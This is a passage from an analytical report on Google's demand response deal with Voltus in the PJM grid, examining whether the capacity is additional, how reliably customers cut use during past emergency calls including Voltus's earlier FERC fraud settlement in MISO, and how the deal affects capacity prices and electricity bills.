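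That example also shows that the options compete, since each megawatt Google cuts itself is one it does not have to buy from Voltus. Flexible data centers and virtual power plants also depend on the same few hours of shortage. As more of either joins the grid, the highest peaks shrink, and the hours just below them become the new peaks. Customers then have to cut back for longer to provide the same benefit, and those longer periods are harder to cover with batteries or air-conditioned houses than with a reactor that runs all day.

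Voltus may face competition from Constellation too. Under their October agreement, Google and Constellation will look for opportunities to develop new generation, storage and demand response, starting in PJM.

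## Is the capacity new, and is there enough of it?

When Constellation upgrades a reactor, the plant produces more power than before, so the added capacity is clearly new. A virtual power plant, however, may consist entirely of equipment people already own. Google wrote that the June agreement "enables new capacity for the system", while Voltus launched Bring Your Own Capacity as a way of "leveraging existing flexibility on the grid". Both descriptions can be true, depending on what "new" means.

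### Three meanings of "new"

Capacity is new to PJM if nobody has sold it there before. It is new to the customer if the customer could not have reduced its electricity use before, for example because it had no battery. Google caused it if it would not have appeared without Google's money.

In each row below, Voltus signs up a customer that can cut its use by 4 megawatts and counts the cut toward Google's total.

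| Customer | New to PJM | New to the customer | Caused by Google | Gain for the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory leaves another aggregator for better pay | No | No | No | None |
| Factory joins for the first time, a year earlier than it would have anyway | Yes | No | For one year | 4 MW for one year |
| Factory joins only because of Google's contract | Yes | No | Yes | 4 MW |
| Store was going to buy a battery and sell its capacity anyway | Yes | Yes | No | None |
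| Store buys a battery because of Google's contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 MW |

A factory that already provides PJM with 4 megawatts of demand reduction adds no capacity by switching aggregators. At the July auction price, Google would spend about $432,000 a year on that factory without making the grid any better prepared for a hot afternoon. A store that buys a battery because of the contract adds 4 megawatts, because it can cut its draw from the grid by that much more than before.

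The switch can still add capacity indirectly. If the old aggregator had already sold the factory's 4 megawatts in PJM's auction, it has to find a replacement or pay PJM a charge. If it finds a replacement that would not otherwise have joined, that adds 4 megawatts.

The grid's gain depends only on whether Google caused the capacity to appear. That is also the hardest thing to prove, because nobody can observe what a factory would have done without the offer. PJM's rejected plan for data centers instead used recent registration for demand response as its test. Registration is easier to check, but the test would have counted a store that was going to buy a battery anyway.

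### What Voltus's promise covers

Guernsey told Canary Media that Google's gigawatt is in addition to what Voltus already bids into PJM's capacity auction. If Voltus keeps to this, it cannot move its existing megawatts into Google's project.

But the promise compares Google's project only with Voltus's own offers. A factory that switched to Voltus from a rival aggregator would count as additional without adding any capacity to PJM. Voltus also competes for customers with utilities, many of which run their own demand response programs. Voltus and Mission:data described those programs to FERC as direct competition, Canary Media reported. After the June deal, Energy Central asked how virtual power plants run by utilities would operate alongside those funded by technology companies. A household that leaves its utility's thermostat program for Voltus's may earn more without giving the grid any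 more capacity.

The promise also lacks a public baseline. Suppose Voltus would have offered 100 more megawatts in the next auction but gives them to Google instead. Its auction offers would stay level and Google's project would grow. Guernsey's statement would still be true, but PJM would have gained nothing.

Google's ban on fossil-fueled backup generators gives some protection, because Voltus cannot transfer customers who depend on them. But Voltus could still use those customers to meet its auction commitments and move its other customers into Google's project. PJM lets aggregators sell capacity before choosing the customers who will provide it, which makes this swap possible. There is no evidence that Voltus has done this, though an outsider would have to see both sets of customers to know. Such a swap would break Guernsey's promise unless Voltus also recruited a gigawatt of new customers.

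Some of the home capacity will come from equipment that households already have. According to PV Tech's *Sunrun signs VPP ‘bring your own capacity’ deal with Voltus*, Sunrun will supply Voltus's data center programs from some of its home solar and battery systems. Those batteries may be new to PJM's capacity market, but their owners did not buy them because of Google. Sunrun might also have found another buyer through its partnership with Tesla and Renew Home.

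A rule change could bring in other homes without Google's help. FERC (2026) ruled against PJM's meter data requirement in July. If a new rule lets in the nearly 20,000 homes Voltus signed up around Chicago, FERC's decision will have made more difference than Google's money.

### Why demand response has been shrinking

Recent PJM auctions give some idea of what would have happened without Google. Aggregators offered 10,912 megawatts of pledges in the auction for 2021/22, when the price was $140 per megawatt-day. For 2028/29 they offered 7,714 megawatts, 29% less, although the price had risen to $325. The amount accepted peaked at 14,833 megawatts for 2015/16, according to RTO Insider's *Access to Meter Data Holding Back Residential DR, CSPs Say*.

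This decline supports the claim that Google's capacity is additional. If more factories did not join at a price of $325, few were probably about to join on their own. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive after the July auction that the current system fails to stimulate demand response. Clara Summers, who runs a grid campaign at the Citizens Utility Board, was concerned that such a cheap and quick resource was shrinking despite high prices. Google's contract offers a commitment through 2040, which the auction does not.

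The decline is also a reason to doubt that Voltus can find a gigawatt. If customers were unwilling to join at $325, a similar payment from Google may not be enough, and Voltus would find it easier to recruit customers who already belong to another program.

Part of the decline may come from customers who now use their flexibility to lower their own capacity charges. Utility Dive quoted an estimate from the energy company Unison Energy that the monthly charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. That gives a factory a strong reason to use less power in the hours that determine its charge. If a factory that can drop no lower than 6 megawatts reduces its peak load contribution from 10 megawatts to 8, it can pledge only 2 megawatts instead of 4, but the other 2 still reduce the demand PJM has to plan for.

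Voltus could persuade that factory to stop managing its own peak and sell all 4 megawatts to Google. The factory's pledge would rise by 2 megawatts, but so would its demand at the peak, so the grid would gain nothing. *Load Management and PRD Review* (Langbein, 2026) lists demand response alongside other programs that reduce the need for capacity. Moving a customer between these programs can also leave the grid with no gain.

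### Records that could show whether it is new

PJM's registrations record which sites each aggregator has signed up and how much they pledge. If Google gave PJM a list of its sites, PJM could compare it with earlier years' registrations to see which customers had switched. Utilities' connection records would show when customers installed their batteries. Checking Guernsey's promise would also require Voltus's total commitments in PJM for a fixed year before the deal, such as 2025/26, and for each year since. Neither company has published any of this.

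Outsiders can watch the regional total instead. McAnany counted 8,821 megawatts of pledges in PJM's emergency program in February 2026. At a rating of 91%, Voltus needs 1,176 megawatts of pledges to supply 1,070 accredited megawatts. If those pledges are all new and nothing else changes, the total should reach about 10,000 megawatts once the project is complete. A total that stayed near 8,800 would suggest, but not prove, that Google had mostly paid for customers PJM already had, because new customers in the project might be replacing others who would have left anyway.

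No outside body has publicly agreed to check whether the capacity is additional. PJM tests whether customers can cut their use, not why they joined. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) lists the market monitor's work, which includes watching for manipulation, market power and flaws in PJM's rules, but not checking a private buyer's claims.

FERC can investigate fraud, and it has already investigated Voltus. In January 2025 it approved a settlement over allegations that Voltus had registered customers in MISO without their knowledge or consent. The settlement cost Voltus $18 million, including a $10.9 million penalty and $7.1 million in returned profits, Utility Dive reported. FERC's enforcement staff alleged that Gregg Dixon, then chief executive, had directed employees to collect customer data from a utility's website. Dixon agreed to pay $1 million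 and leave the board.

That case was about MISO and a former chief executive, and it does not show that anything is wrong with Google's project. But it is a good reason not to rely on an aggregator's own count of its customers. The investigation also took more than three years, judging by the case number on FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025), which dates from the agency's 2021 fiscal year. An investigation that long in PJM could outlast the period in which Voltus plans to build the gigawatt.

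### How much of PJM's need it covers

Stan reported that the companies called the project one of the largest known portfolios of small resources that an operator of very large data centers has deployed. But it is small compared with PJM's needs. The table compares the 1,070 megawatts added in October with several totals, including the July 2026 record reported in *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026).

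| Compared with | Total (MW) | Share covered by 1,070 MW |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's auction shortfall for 2028/29 | 6,831 | 16% |
| Demand response PJM secured for 2028/29 | 7,365 | 15% |
| Forecast growth in large loads by the early 2030s | 30,000 to 34,000 | 3% to 4% |
| Virtual power plants in North America, 2025 | 37,500 | 3% |
| PJM's record peak demand | 168,158 | 0.6% |

The project would meet the largest share of PJM's need if that need is measured by the auction shortfall, and the share would be larger still if utilities' lower forecasts prove right. But Voltus probably won't finish the project in time for 2028/29.

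The growth in large loads is a better guide to the long-term problem. PJM projected that data centers would add up to about 6 gigawatts a year through 2030, and at that pace 1,070 megawatts equals about nine weeks of growth. To cover 30 to 34 gigawatts of growth, PJM would need roughly 28 to 32 gigawatts of accredited capacity, about four times all the demand response it secured for 2028/29. Even if demand response returned to its 2015/16 record, it would not cover most of that growth. Virtual power plants could supply a useful part of the capacity, but most would have to come from elsewhere.

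A gigawatt is also large for any one part of PJM. The auction accepted 755 accredited megawatts of demand response in the zone of Dominion, the utility that serves much of northern Virginia's data center cluster. Voltus would have to more than double that amount to put the whole project there, so it will almost certainly have to recruit across several states.

### How much flexible demand is left

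PJM publishes what customers have already offered, which is a poor measure of what they could offer. According to McAnany's figures, customers in the voluntary economic program have roughly 950 megawatts of capability that the emergency program doesn't count. That is close to the size of Google's project, but these customers can currently choose when to respond, and many may not want a year-round obligation.

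The 2015/16 record suggests that businesses once had several gigawatts more to offer, but some of those customers had to respond only in summer, and PJM now requires more. Some factories have probably closed since then, and others may have started managing their own peak demand.

Homes are the least developed source. Residential demand response is "just a fraction of the market now", according to RTO Insider's *Voltus, Mission:data Argue Data Access Issues Stymie Residential DR in PJM*. Voltus estimates that smart thermostats could provide at least 4.9 gigawatts, which would take 4.9 million homes at one kilowatt each. PJM has 67 million people, or around 27 million households at 2.5 people each, so nearly one household in five would have to join. Fewer would be enough if each home could cut more, but reaching 4.9 gigawatts would still take a much more successful program than Voltus can expect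 by 2030.

Google's project needs much less than that. The next table shows how many customers it would take to supply 1,070 accredited megawatts, using PJM's 91% rating.

| Source of the capacity | Cut per site | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average site in PJM's emergency program | 420 kW | 2,800 |
| Houses with batteries, short call | 3 kW | 390,000 |
| Houses with 12 kWh batteries, seven-hour call | 1.7 kW | 690,000 |
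| Houses with smart thermostats | 1 kW | 1.18 million |
| Four-fifths businesses, one-fifth houses with thermostats | 420 kW and 1 kW | 2,200 businesses and 235,000 houses |

If businesses supplied all the capacity, Voltus would need about one new site for every seven or eight already in the emergency program. That seems achievable over three or four years, although the remaining sites are probably smaller than average because aggregators have an incentive to recruit the largest ones first. The number needed also depends on location, since the average site can cut about 820 kilowatts in American Electric Power's zone but 280 around Baltimore. Voltus would need about 1,400 sites of the first size or 4,200 of the second.

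### Signing up customers and keeping them

The only public sign of progress is Guernsey's statement to Heatmap News that the first phase is oversubscribed. She has not published the number of customers or said how many have signed contracts. If the first phase is the 100 megawatts from June, Voltus could fill it with about 260 average business sites. A company that manages 9 gigawatts should be able to find that many, so filling the first phase is weak evidence that Voltus can supply the remaining 1,070 megawatts.

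Voltus's national portfolio has grown by an average of about 900 megawatts a year since 2016. To build the rest of the Google project in three or four years, Voltus would have to add capacity in one region at 30% to 40% of that rate, without backup generators and in addition to its other business there.

Equipment costs are not a serious obstacle for businesses. At the $2,000 per commercial site that Shah described, equipping 2,800 sites would cost $5.6 million, compared with about $127 million a year for the capacity at the July auction price. Sales staff and visits to factories would add to the equipment cost. Installing the same equipment in 1.18 million homes would cost almost $2.4 billion.

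Voltus can avoid most of that cost by using devices that other companies already control. Octopus will contribute groups of thermostats, electric vehicles and home batteries, among other resources, according to Power Magazine's *‘Flexibility-as-a-Service’ Gains U.S. Foothold with New Voltus–Octopus Partnership*. Octopus has to find the customers and will presumably want part of Google's payment for doing so. Voltus can also recruit households itself, as it did with the nearly 20,000 homes around Chicago, but at one kilowatt each, those homes would supply less than 2% of the October expansion.

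Keeping customers through 2040 may be harder than finding them. Voltus has not published how many leave each year, but the pledges offered in PJM's auctions fell by an average of almost 5% a year between 2021/22 and 2028/29. If Google's project shrank at that rate, Voltus would have to replace about 50 megawatts a year to stay at 1,070 megawatts. New customers offset some of the regional losses, so the rate at which customers left was probably higher. Long contracts and steady payments should help Voltus lose customers more slowly.

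Voltus will probably have to replace households more often than factories. If a tenth of 235,000 participating households moved each year, Voltus would have to sign up 23,500 new occupants or other homes a year to maintain the fifth of the project that households supply. A thermostat or battery often stays with the house, but the next owner still has to agree to let Voltus use it.

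## Do customers cut their use when called on?

Customers who stay enrolled until 2040 help the grid only if they cut their use when PJM calls. Across six calls in summer 2025, they delivered about two-thirds of the cuts they had pledged. In extreme cold, PJM credited them with meeting their commitments in full, but demand on the grid fell by much less than the amount they had committed to cut.

PJM now calls on these customers more often. In *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, Souder (2026), who runs system operations at PJM, counted 15 days with calls between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, compared with eight in the decade from 2015 to 2024.

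### The record since 2022

The table combines figures from PJM and its market monitor. For the December 2022 and July 2026 calls, "called on" means the cut that aggregators told PJM to expect. For summer 2025, it means the capacity they had committed. A dash means no figure is available.

| Date | Called on (MW) | Delivered (MW) | PJM's result | Monitor's result | How PJM measured the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
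| 23 Dec 2022 | 4,336 | 1,100 | 25% | – | From the customers' baseline |
| 24 Dec 2022 | 7,400 | 2,400 | 32% | – | From the customers' baseline |
| 23 June 2025 | 1,387 | 876 | 63% | 69% | From their past peak |
| 24 June 2025 | 4,053 | 2,936 | 72% | 71% | From their past peak |
| 25 June 2025 | 1,687 | 1,041 | 62% | 69% | From their past peak |
| 28 July 2025 | 571 | 386 | 68% | 72% | From their past peak |
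| 29 July 2025 | 4,038 | 2,607 | 65% | 70% | From their past peak |
| 11 Aug 2025 | 226 | 120 | 53% | – | From their past peak |
| 25 Jan 2026 | – | – | about 100% | 58% | From their past peak |
| 2 July 2026 | 6,113 | – | – | – | Forecast only |
| 3 July 2026 | 5,037 | – | – | – | Forecast only |

The December 2022 megawatt figures come from Utility Dive's account of PJM's review. PJM's summer 2025 results come from *Load Management Event Performance (Summer 2025) and Associated Next Steps* (Langbein, 2025).

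### Winter Storm Elliott

During Winter Storm Elliott, just before Christmas 2022, PJM called on demand response across the region for a total of 23 hours over two days. *Load Management and PRD Performance* (O'Neill, 2023) reported that customers exceeded their capacity commitments, with scores of about 119% on the first day and 129% on the second. But demand fell by only a quarter to a third of what aggregators had told PJM's operators to expect.

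Both results can be correct because PJM's capacity score gives credit to businesses that are already closed. The second day was a Saturday and Christmas Eve. Monitoring Analytics later pointed out that many customers were already using less power when PJM called, so they had very little left to cut.

During the emergency on 23 December, operators expected customers to cut their use by 4,336 megawatts and got 1,100. Even so, Utility Dive reported that demand response and price responsive demand together produced about 5% of the megawatts that earned bonuses for exceeding obligations. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) recommended reviewing whether the bonus calculations reflected the real benefit to reliability.

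Even on PJM's own capacity measure, O'Neill put price responsive demand at only about 42% of its commitment on the first day and 54% on the second.

Customers did better on an earlier call, delivering 86% of the expected cut after a storm caused widespread outages in Ohio, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2022).

### Summer 2025

PJM and its market monitor got similar results for the summer of 2025, differing by no more than seven percentage points on the five days they both measured. On a hot working day, most businesses' electricity use is close to its usual peak, so it matters less whether the calculation starts from that peak or from an estimate of that day's use.

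PJM's result is lower than the monitor's on four of the five days. One likely reason is that PJM compared the cuts with everything aggregators had committed, including capacity for which they had not registered enough customers. The monitor looked only at registered customers.

Either way, about a third of the capacity was missing. Langbein later told aggregators that customers must not decide for themselves whether a cut is "economic", which suggests that some had. Many customers also had little practice at cutting their use. Advanced Energy United, a trade group, noted in *This Summer's Weather Highlighted the Critical Role of Demand Response* that PJM was calling on businesses it had not called in earlier summers, sometimes on several days.

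The results did not get noticeably worse over successive days of calls. The monitor's figures for 23, 24 and 25 June were 69%, 71% and 69%. That is reassuring for a three-day heat wave, but it does not show how customers would respond to a tenth or twentieth call in one summer.

The evidence that long calls are a problem is weaker. The lowest score, 53%, came on 11 August, when PJM called on customers around Baltimore for about 10 hours. However, that call covered only 226 megawatts, and scores for calls of four to seven hours did not clearly fall as calls got longer.

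The monitor's figures also suggest that PJM paid for a larger reduction than customers made. Over the five days in June and July, customers received energy payments for about 52,800 megawatt-hours, but the monitor measured a reduction of about 40,800. The monitor does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that customers who used more than their baseline lowered the monitor's total but did not have to pay anything back.

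Voltus's results are not public. S&P Global reported that it was unclear which aggregators in PJM had done well or badly.

### The calls of 2026

On Sunday, 25 January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, PJM called on customers around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory to cut their electricity use from 2:30 to 7 p.m. A store that was closed that day could easily have earned credit for exceeding its pledge, as in the monitor's example. Monitoring Analytics spoke to aggregators after the call and found that some customers had chosen not to comply. Many others seemed unable to cut back in extreme cold, and neither group paid a penalty.

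PJM's next big test came during the July heat wave, when it called on customers throughout the region on 2 July, some for eight hours, and again on 3 July for up to nine. Micek reported 6,113 and 5,037 megawatts as preliminary demand response performance for the two days, but Baker's presentation lists these figures as the cuts aggregators expected to make. Meter data was due in mid-September, and PJM had not announced final results by early December.

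Aggregators already expected less than customers had pledged. The 6,113 megawatts they expected were about three-quarters of the 8,020 they had offered in the auction for that year. Their estimate for the next day, when many businesses closed for the Independence Day holiday, was 18% lower.

July's record peak of 168,158 megawatts is also uncertain without those results, because it includes PJM's estimate of how much customers cut. If customers delivered only two-thirds of the expected 6,113 megawatts, the same share as in summer 2025, the peak would be closer to 166,800 megawatts, still above the previous record from 2006.

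PJM called on customers in the same three utility zones in May, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection* (2026), and made further calls in September and October. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026) explains why operators needed the September cuts but doesn't report how much customers cut their use.

### Factories, thermostats and batteries

PJM does not publish separate results for factories, thermostats and batteries. The nearest substitute is Langbein's comparison of utilities with other aggregators in summer 2025, when utilities delivered 112% of their commitments and the other aggregators delivered 61%.

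Utilities run many of the thermostat programs in PJM but also enroll businesses, and Langbein did not say which equipment they controlled, so it is unclear whether this result means that homes respond more reliably than businesses. The utilities' high score comes mostly from two calls that covered the whole region. On three smaller calls near the East Coast, they scored about 81%, calculated by subtracting the aggregators' figures from the totals. The region-wide results may therefore depend partly on a few strong programs farther west.

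A thermostat has an advantage over a factory because nobody has to stop a production line when the signal arrives, but the cut in power use shrinks as the house warms up. If an air conditioner uses 2.5 kilowatts on a 95°F afternoon and Voltus raises the setting from 75°F to 78°F, the saving starts at 2.5 kilowatts but drops to less than 0.4 kilowatts once the house reaches 78°F.

For 10,000 such homes, the total reduction would start at 25 megawatts and fall below 4. If a tenth of the residents overrode the change, it would fall to about 3.4. When the call ended, the air conditioners would use more power than usual to cool the houses again. An extra kilowatt in each home would add 10 megawatts to demand. This rebound would do little harm at 9:30 p.m. but could be serious at 6 p.m.

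These numbers are illustrative. Google and Voltus have not published the average cut per device, how many people override the changes, or how large the rebound is. The New England program that cut peak demand by 375 megawatts shows that small devices can together make a large cut, but that regional total does not show how much each thermostat contributed or for how long.

A home battery can hold its output steady without making anyone uncomfortable, but only until it runs out. With 12 kilowatt-hours stored, it could average no more than 1.5 kilowatts through the eight-hour call of 2 July. It could recharge overnight before a call the next afternoon.

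### Why winter is harder

Severe cold can last for days, whereas a summer emergency usually eases in the evening, when the air cools and people turn down their air conditioning. Monitoring Analytics (2026) noted that temperatures in the region were at or below 10°F between 22 and 30 January, during Winter Storm Fern. PJM warned that demand could exceed 130,000 megawatts for seven straight days, which it had never experienced in winter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Grid operator scrambles to prevent blackouts from record demand in winter storm*.

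Winter demand also tends to peak in both the morning and the evening. Langbein warned aggregators before the winter of 2025/26 that PJM might call on them for both peaks. If PJM called from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 5 to 9 p.m., a 12-kilowatt-hour battery could supply 3 kilowatts during each call. But it would have to recharge in the seven hours between them, drawing at least 1.7 kilowatts from a grid still under strain.

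Customers can also cut less electricity use in winter. A store can dim its lights and let the building warm slightly in July, but in January it has to keep its pipes from freezing. Homes with gas heating can cut very little. Homes with electric heating could cut more, but going without heat for long in 10°F weather is dangerous.

Data centers make these long events harder because their demand barely changes. If a 100-megawatt data center relies on factories and homes to offset its demand in a shortage, those customers have to be able to cut their use at 6 a.m. in January as well as at 6 p.m. in July, and on the fifth cold day as well as the first.

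The same steady demand can bring shortages in mild weather. Power plants and transmission lines close for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand used to fall much further. PJM called on demand response in the week of 17 September 2026, even though demand that day peaked just below 127,000 megawatts, about a quarter lower than the July record. By 18 September, about 21% of the system's capacity was out of service. PJM called on demand response again on 13 and 14 October, in weather that Souder described as unseasonably warm but not extreme.

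Adjusting thermostats saves little power on such days, because many air conditioners are barely running. Factories and batteries should do better. A project that supplies data centers all year therefore needs a mix of customers.

If customers don't cut their use enough, PJM can tell data centers to run on their backup generators. By mid-October 2026, the Department of Energy had issued nine orders that year giving PJM this authority over large customers, but PJM had never used it. PJM warned on 2 and 3 July that it might, according to its log of that month's emergency measures (PJM, 2026).

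### Customers who did not know they had signed up

Customers cannot answer a call if they do not know they are enrolled, which was an issue in Voltus's $18 million settlement over its registrations in MISO. FERC approved the settlement on 6 January 2025, in an order covering October 2016 to June 2020.

MISO did not require proof that a customer had signed a contract, so Voltus could register a customer with an account number and meter data from Ameren Illinois, a local utility. In 2017 Gregg Dixon, then Voltus's chief executive, and an employee developed a program called Scranta, which submitted tens of millions of possible account numbers to Ameren's website and saved data from the ones that worked.

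Voltus registered one company as a source of 5 megawatts even though the company had told Voltus that it could not "reduce power at all". In 2019 Voltus registered a group of 144 customers for 146 megawatts, though none of them were under contract. It supported the registration with simulated tests indicating that nearly all of them could shut down completely. Voltus replaced 70% of the group's capacity before the delivery year began.

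Voltus also overstated how much willing customers could cut their use. One customer had agreed to an estimate of 21 megawatts, but Voltus registered it for 41. The table shows the capacity Voltus sold in MISO without a contract or beyond what the customer had agreed to.

| Delivery year | Uncontracted or above contract (MW) | Share of Voltus's MISO portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 219 | 96% |
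| 2018/19 | 295 | 49% |
| 2019/20 | 326 | 45% |
| 2020/21 | 231 | 29% |

Most of the customers behind the 96% figure had agreed to take part but withdrew after the auction price was lower than expected. Voltus kept their capacity payments, about $120,000, and did not tell MISO they had left.

Voltus told investigators that it was selling a "pipeline" of expected customers and planned to replace any missing ones with real customers before the delivery year. It said this was common in the industry, and MISO had allowed some replacements. But Voltus replaced only 22% of the uncontracted or overstated capacity in 2018/19 and 46% in 2019/20. Its employees also discussed listing customers in a way that would "ensure" MISO never called on them.

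FERC's enforcement staff concluded that Dixon had run a fraudulent scheme and that Voltus had broken MISO's market rules. Dixon and Voltus agreed to the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied the violations. Voltus must also send FERC reports on its compliance.

Voltus says it stopped selling uncontracted capacity in spring 2020, after MISO said it would no longer allow the replacements and before the investigation began. In October 2021, MISO started requiring aggregators to upload signed contract pages. Voltus has since had another dispute with MISO over stricter testing and proof of contracts, arguing that these would harm demand response, according to RTO Insider's *EL25-52*.

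PJM now calls on customers often enough that a large group of imaginary participants would be hard to hide. But its formula would still credit any who happened to be using less power than their past peak.

### How far tests, penalties and spare customers help

A yearly test can show that a customer has working equipment and knows what to do, but not that the customer will respond for eight hours in a heat wave, or on a freezing Sunday. Monitoring Analytics objected that if PJM calls an aggregator's customers only in less serious emergencies, the aggregator's performance for the whole year can be judged on a two-hour test, even if those customers did badly in the real calls.

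PJM also tried to use real results to limit what aggregators could offer in the 2027/28 auction. Aggregators that had delivered less than 85% in summer 2025 had to offer less capacity from existing customers or prove that those customers would do better. In Langbein's example, an aggregator with 300 megawatts of existing pledges could offer only 263.5. That should be a strong incentive, because the aggregator loses a sale rather than just paying a fine. But total pledges offered fell by only 82 megawatts from the year before. Either most aggregators persuaded PJM that their customers would improve, or new customers made up for the reductions.

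The penalties that begin in June 2028 will also give customers a reason to respond, though a customer could ignore the calls in a typical summer and still make money. Google could ask for tougher penalties in its own contract, which would compensate it after a failure but wouldn't supply the missing power when it was needed.

Voltus can enroll extra customers in case some don't cut their use as promised. To supply 1,070 accredited megawatts at PJM's 91% rating, it has to deliver cuts of 1,176 megawatts. The table shows how many megawatts it would have to enroll at different delivery rates, and how much capacity revenue each would earn at the July auction price, before Voltus takes its share.

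| Share customers deliver | Flexibility Voltus must enroll (MW) | Revenue per enrolled MW |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,176 | $108,000 |
| 67%, PJM's result for summer 2025 | 1,755 | $72,000 |
| 58%, the monitor's result for January 2026 | 2,028 | $63,000 |

The extra customers would make the project more dependable, but each would earn less unless Google paid more. Voltus would also need to recruit nearly 600 more megawatts of flexibility just to match the summer result, and even the first 1,176 megawatts may be difficult to recruit.

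Spare customers work best when failures are unrelated. If one factory has a broken switch and another has an urgent order, hundreds of others can cover for them, but extreme cold affects everyone. If Voltus enrolled 1,755 megawatts to allow for a summer like 2025 and customers then delivered only 58% in a winter storm, it would still be about 160 megawatts short. Google could cover that gap by pausing some of its own computing, which it controls directly and which uses as much power in January as in July.

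## What the deal does to electricity bills

The deal may not lower bills for nonparticipants, even if every customer Voltus enrolls responds when PJM calls on them. Participants earn about $108 a year for each kilowatt at the July auction price, before Voltus takes its share. At that price, a household with a 3-kilowatt peak pays about $356 a year for capacity, so most participants will still pay far more for capacity than they earn from it. Nonparticipants gain only if the extra gigawatt lowers a price they pay, and it probably won't lower the price of capacity before mid-2030.

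### What data centers have added to capacity costs

Joseph Bowring, president of the market monitor Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38%. His firm estimates what each auction would have cost if PJM's demand forecast had excluded existing and expected data centers, and attributes the difference to them.

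The table shows the results for the last four auctions in billions of dollars, each rounded separately. The 2025/26 figure comes from RTO Insider, and the 2026/27 figure is Bowring's four-auction total of $29.4 billion minus the other three auctions.

| Delivery year | Auction cost | Attributed to data centers | Cost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| 2026/27 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
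| 2027/28 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 2028/29 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 10.1 |

The cost attributed to data centers fell even though PJM's forecast included more of them. This happened because the price cap held the total near $16 billion while other factors almost doubled what the cost would have been without data centers.

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission blames a combination of growing demand, plant retirements and slow construction. That is a problem for the monitor's method because taking data centers out of the forecast lowers the price, but so would bringing back some of the closed plants, and the two calculations would count many of the same dollars. The causes also affect each other. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) found that uncertainty about data center growth, along with PJM's plans to change its market, has made investors reluctant to build.

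*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) attributes a rise of about 20% in the region's power bills mostly to the design of PJM's auction and the way PJM models supply and demand.

The $6.3 billion also includes capacity that data centers pay for themselves. At the July price, each gigawatt of data centers adds about $112 million a year to what their suppliers must pay for capacity. Some of the rest may come from forecasts of data center demand. Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 came from data centers not yet built.

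The monitor's numbers are therefore a reasonable estimate of what the auctions would have cost without data centers, but a poor way to assign blame for the costs. They also cover only capacity costs. Data centers accounted for 9% of all PJM wholesale costs, or about $5.1 billion, in the first part of 2026, Howland reported in August.

### Why a gigawatt would not have lowered the July price

The July auction ended 6,831 megawatts short, with the price at its $325 cap. If Voltus's 1,070 accredited megawatts had been available, the shortfall would have been 5,761 megawatts and the price would still have been $325.

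Customers would have paid $127 million, or 0.8%, more because PJM would have bought more capacity at the same price. That is about 23 cents a month for the household with a 3-kilowatt peak. In return, the region would have been less likely to run short. PJM calculated that filling the whole gap would have added about $0.8 billion to costs.

PJM's demand curve shows how far the price was from falling. Under the new curve, which Spees, Newell and Thompson (2025) described in an affidavit, PJM pays the top price until supply reaches 99% of its requirement. The price then falls in a straight line to half the top price at 101.5%, and in another to zero at 106%.

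Without the cap, the top price for 2028/29 would have been about $555. The cap cuts off the part of the demand curve above $325, and the curve falls to that price when supply reaches about 101% of the requirement. Excluding utilities that arrange their own supply, the requirement was about 145,149 megawatts, and PJM bought 138,318. It needed roughly 8,400 megawatts more, almost eight times the October expansion, before the price would have dropped below the cap.

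A lower forecast could have the same effect, but it would have to be much lower. In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM to prepare to reduce its forecast before the next auction (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). Mills (2026), PJM's chief executive, replied that the reduction would not affect consumers' bills because demand would have to fall substantially before the price dropped below the cap. By the estimate above, the forecast peak for the July auction would have had to be about 8,800 megawatts lower.

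In November, the monitor and state advocates expected their request to save billions of dollars, Howland reported. But they wanted PJM to take out data centers altogether, a far bigger change than trimming the forecast, so Mills could be right about the smaller change even if the advocates are right about the larger one.

### PJM's re-run without the cap

PJM also ran the July auction again without the cap or the floor. In that rerun, the cost rose from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion. The price was $554.72 per megawatt-day in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois, where transmission lines could not bring in enough power from elsewhere.

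The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $3.2 billion in the auction for 2026/27, according to Utility Dive, and PJM's simulated price for 2027/28 implies a saving of about $9.6 billion more. These figures are rough because PJM reused offers that sellers had made knowing the cap was in place. The cap may raise costs later. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new power plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be worth building.

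In the re-run, another gigawatt would not have lowered the $555 price, because the price starts to fall only when supply reaches 99% of the requirement. PJM obtained only 77 megawatts more than in the real auction, which was all the year-round capacity left on offer, and supply was only about 95% of the requirement. Another 1,070 megawatts would have raised it to 96%. PJM would have paid $555 for that capacity too, adding $217 million to the total.

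*Proposal to Extend The Price Cap and Price Floor* (Lu, 2026) supports this reading of the re-run. Before the auction, Lu, a lawyer for PJM, estimated that the ordinary curve's maximum price would be about $550, almost exactly the simulated price.

Northern Illinois could be an exception. Its higher price added about $1.7 billion to the cost of the re-run. According to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), the amount of power the area can import in an emergency fell by nearly 60% in a year. If Voltus recruited its customers there, it might lower the local price. But the area has its own demand curve, and if its price was also at the top of that curve, a gigawatt might not have been enough to lower it.

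### What a gigawatt saves once the price can move

An extra gigawatt becomes very valuable when supply is close to the requirement and no cap applies. Suppose PJM has exactly the 145,149 megawatts it needs:

1. Between 99% and 101.5% of the requirement, the price falls from $555 to $277. That range covers 3,629 megawatts, so each additional megawatt lowers the price by about 7.6 cents.
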